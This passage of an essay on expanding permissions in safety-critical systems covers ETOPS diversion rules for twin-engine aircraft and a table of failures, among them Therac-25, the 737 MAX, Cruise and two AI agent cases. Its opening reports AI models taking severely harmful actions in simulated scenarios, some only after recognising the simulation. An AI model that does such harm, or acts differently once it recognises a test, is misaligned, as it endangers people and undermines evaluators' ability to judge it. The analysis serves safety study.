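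In a simulated copy of one scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would do real harm.

### How twin-engine aircraft earned longer routes

Aviation also has an example of permission that mostly followed the evidence. From 1953, American rules required twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, flying on one engine, because the piston engines of the time failed often. Jet engines proved far more reliable, and in 1985 the FAA began to allow longer distances under a programme called ETOPS.

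For each combination of aircraft and engine, the main gate was how often engines shut down in flight across all the airlines that used it:

| Longest permitted diversion | Most shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Chance of losing the second engine during the diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 240 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 25,000 |

The last column assumes that the two engines fail independently. For a three-hour diversion, the chance that the remaining engine fails is 3 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.00006. The permitted shutdown rate falls faster than the diversion time grows, so each step lowers this risk even though the aircraft flies further from an airport. The gate also had a published pass mark, unlike the measures behind Boeing's later production cap.

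Airlines normally had to operate the aircraft for a year before they could use the 120-minute limit, then fly for a year under that limit before moving to 180 minutes. Regulators couldn't judge the risk of fires in the hold from an engine's record, so they separately required fire suppression to last for the whole diversion plus 15 minutes. They also restricted airlines from having the same mechanic service both engines during one visit, since the mechanic could make the same mistake on both.

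In the 1990s Boeing asked for an exception that would let its new 777 start with a 180-minute limit, before any airline had used it. It offered evidence from design reviews, long engine tests and a trial of about 1,000 flights. The FAA agreed in 1995. European regulators allowed only 120 minutes and required a year of service before extending the limit.

The trial flights alone could not have justified 180-minute diversions. To show a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours by the rule of three, an operator needs 150,000 engine hours without a shutdown. If the trial flights lasted two hours each, they supplied about 4,000 engine hours, which could rule out only rates above 0.75 per 1,000, nearly 40 times the limit. The FAA's decision therefore depended on whether the design reviews had dealt with the causes of earlier engine failures. The 777 went on to have a very good record, which suggests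 that the engineers were right about that aircraft, but one success can't show that the method would work for the next aircraft. European regulators still came to accept the method, and in 2014 they approved the Airbus A350 for diversions of up to 370 minutes before it had carried a paying passenger.

Regulators have also reduced ETOPS limits. In 2018 they cut the limit for some Boeing 787s from 330 minutes to 140 after finding cracks in engine blades. If one engine stopped, the other would have to work harder for hours, which could make its blades crack and fail. The two failures were therefore not independent, so multiplying their rates would have made a long diversion look safer than it was.

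### Recurring faults

Several of the same faults appear in the five cases that went wrong:

| Case | Missing safeguard | Changed conditions | Commercial pressure | Who lacked information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Separate protective circuits | Operators typed faster | Not established | Hospitals, about earlier overdoses |
| 737 MAX | A second trigger condition and a second sensor | Low-speed flight | Keeping pilot training cheap | FAA engineers, about the 2016 change |
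| Cruise | A driver who could notice the pedestrian | A person trapped under the car | Charging fares and growing | Regulators, about the dragging |
| Test inbox | The instruction to wait | A much larger inbox | None apparent | The user, about the lost instruction |
| Anthropic's tests | Isolation from the internet | Real targets | Not established | Anthropic and Irregular, about the open connection |

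In every case, a safeguard that people had relied on was absent or had stopped working. In the Therac-25 and inbox cases, that safeguard had also been partly responsible for the earlier good record. Before removing a safeguard or using a system where the safeguard may not work, a company can count how often it has been triggered. If the Therac-20's users had reported each blown fuse as a prevented overdose, its software would have had a poor record.

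A duty to report could have helped in the Boeing and Cruise cases, because both companies knew things that their regulators did not. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular knew that the connection was open, so no reporting rule could have helped until somebody tested it. The same is true of the TGN1412 trial and the first Ariane 5 launch, where the people in charge were mistaken about how the new setting differed from the old one.

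Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The question about a single sensor on the 737 MAX seems decisive now, but engineers on a large project ask thousands of questions, and most aren't followed by a crash. A fair test of a warning would also count the times someone raised a similar concern and nothing went wrong.

These cases can't be used to estimate how often gradual expansion fails, because most are well known only because they failed. ETOPS is included because it mostly succeeded, so it doesn't correct the bias. Even the faults that recur across the cases may be poor predictors of failure. Suppose 1% of expansion steps fail, and commercial pressure was present in 80% of the failures. If it was also present in 80% of the successes, a step taken under pressure still has a 1% chance of failing. If it was present in only 10% of the successes, the chance is about 7.5%.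 To find out which figure is closer to the truth, researchers would have to study a complete set of steps chosen without regard to how they turned out, such as every request to extend an ETOPS limit or every new permission that one company gave its agents in a year.
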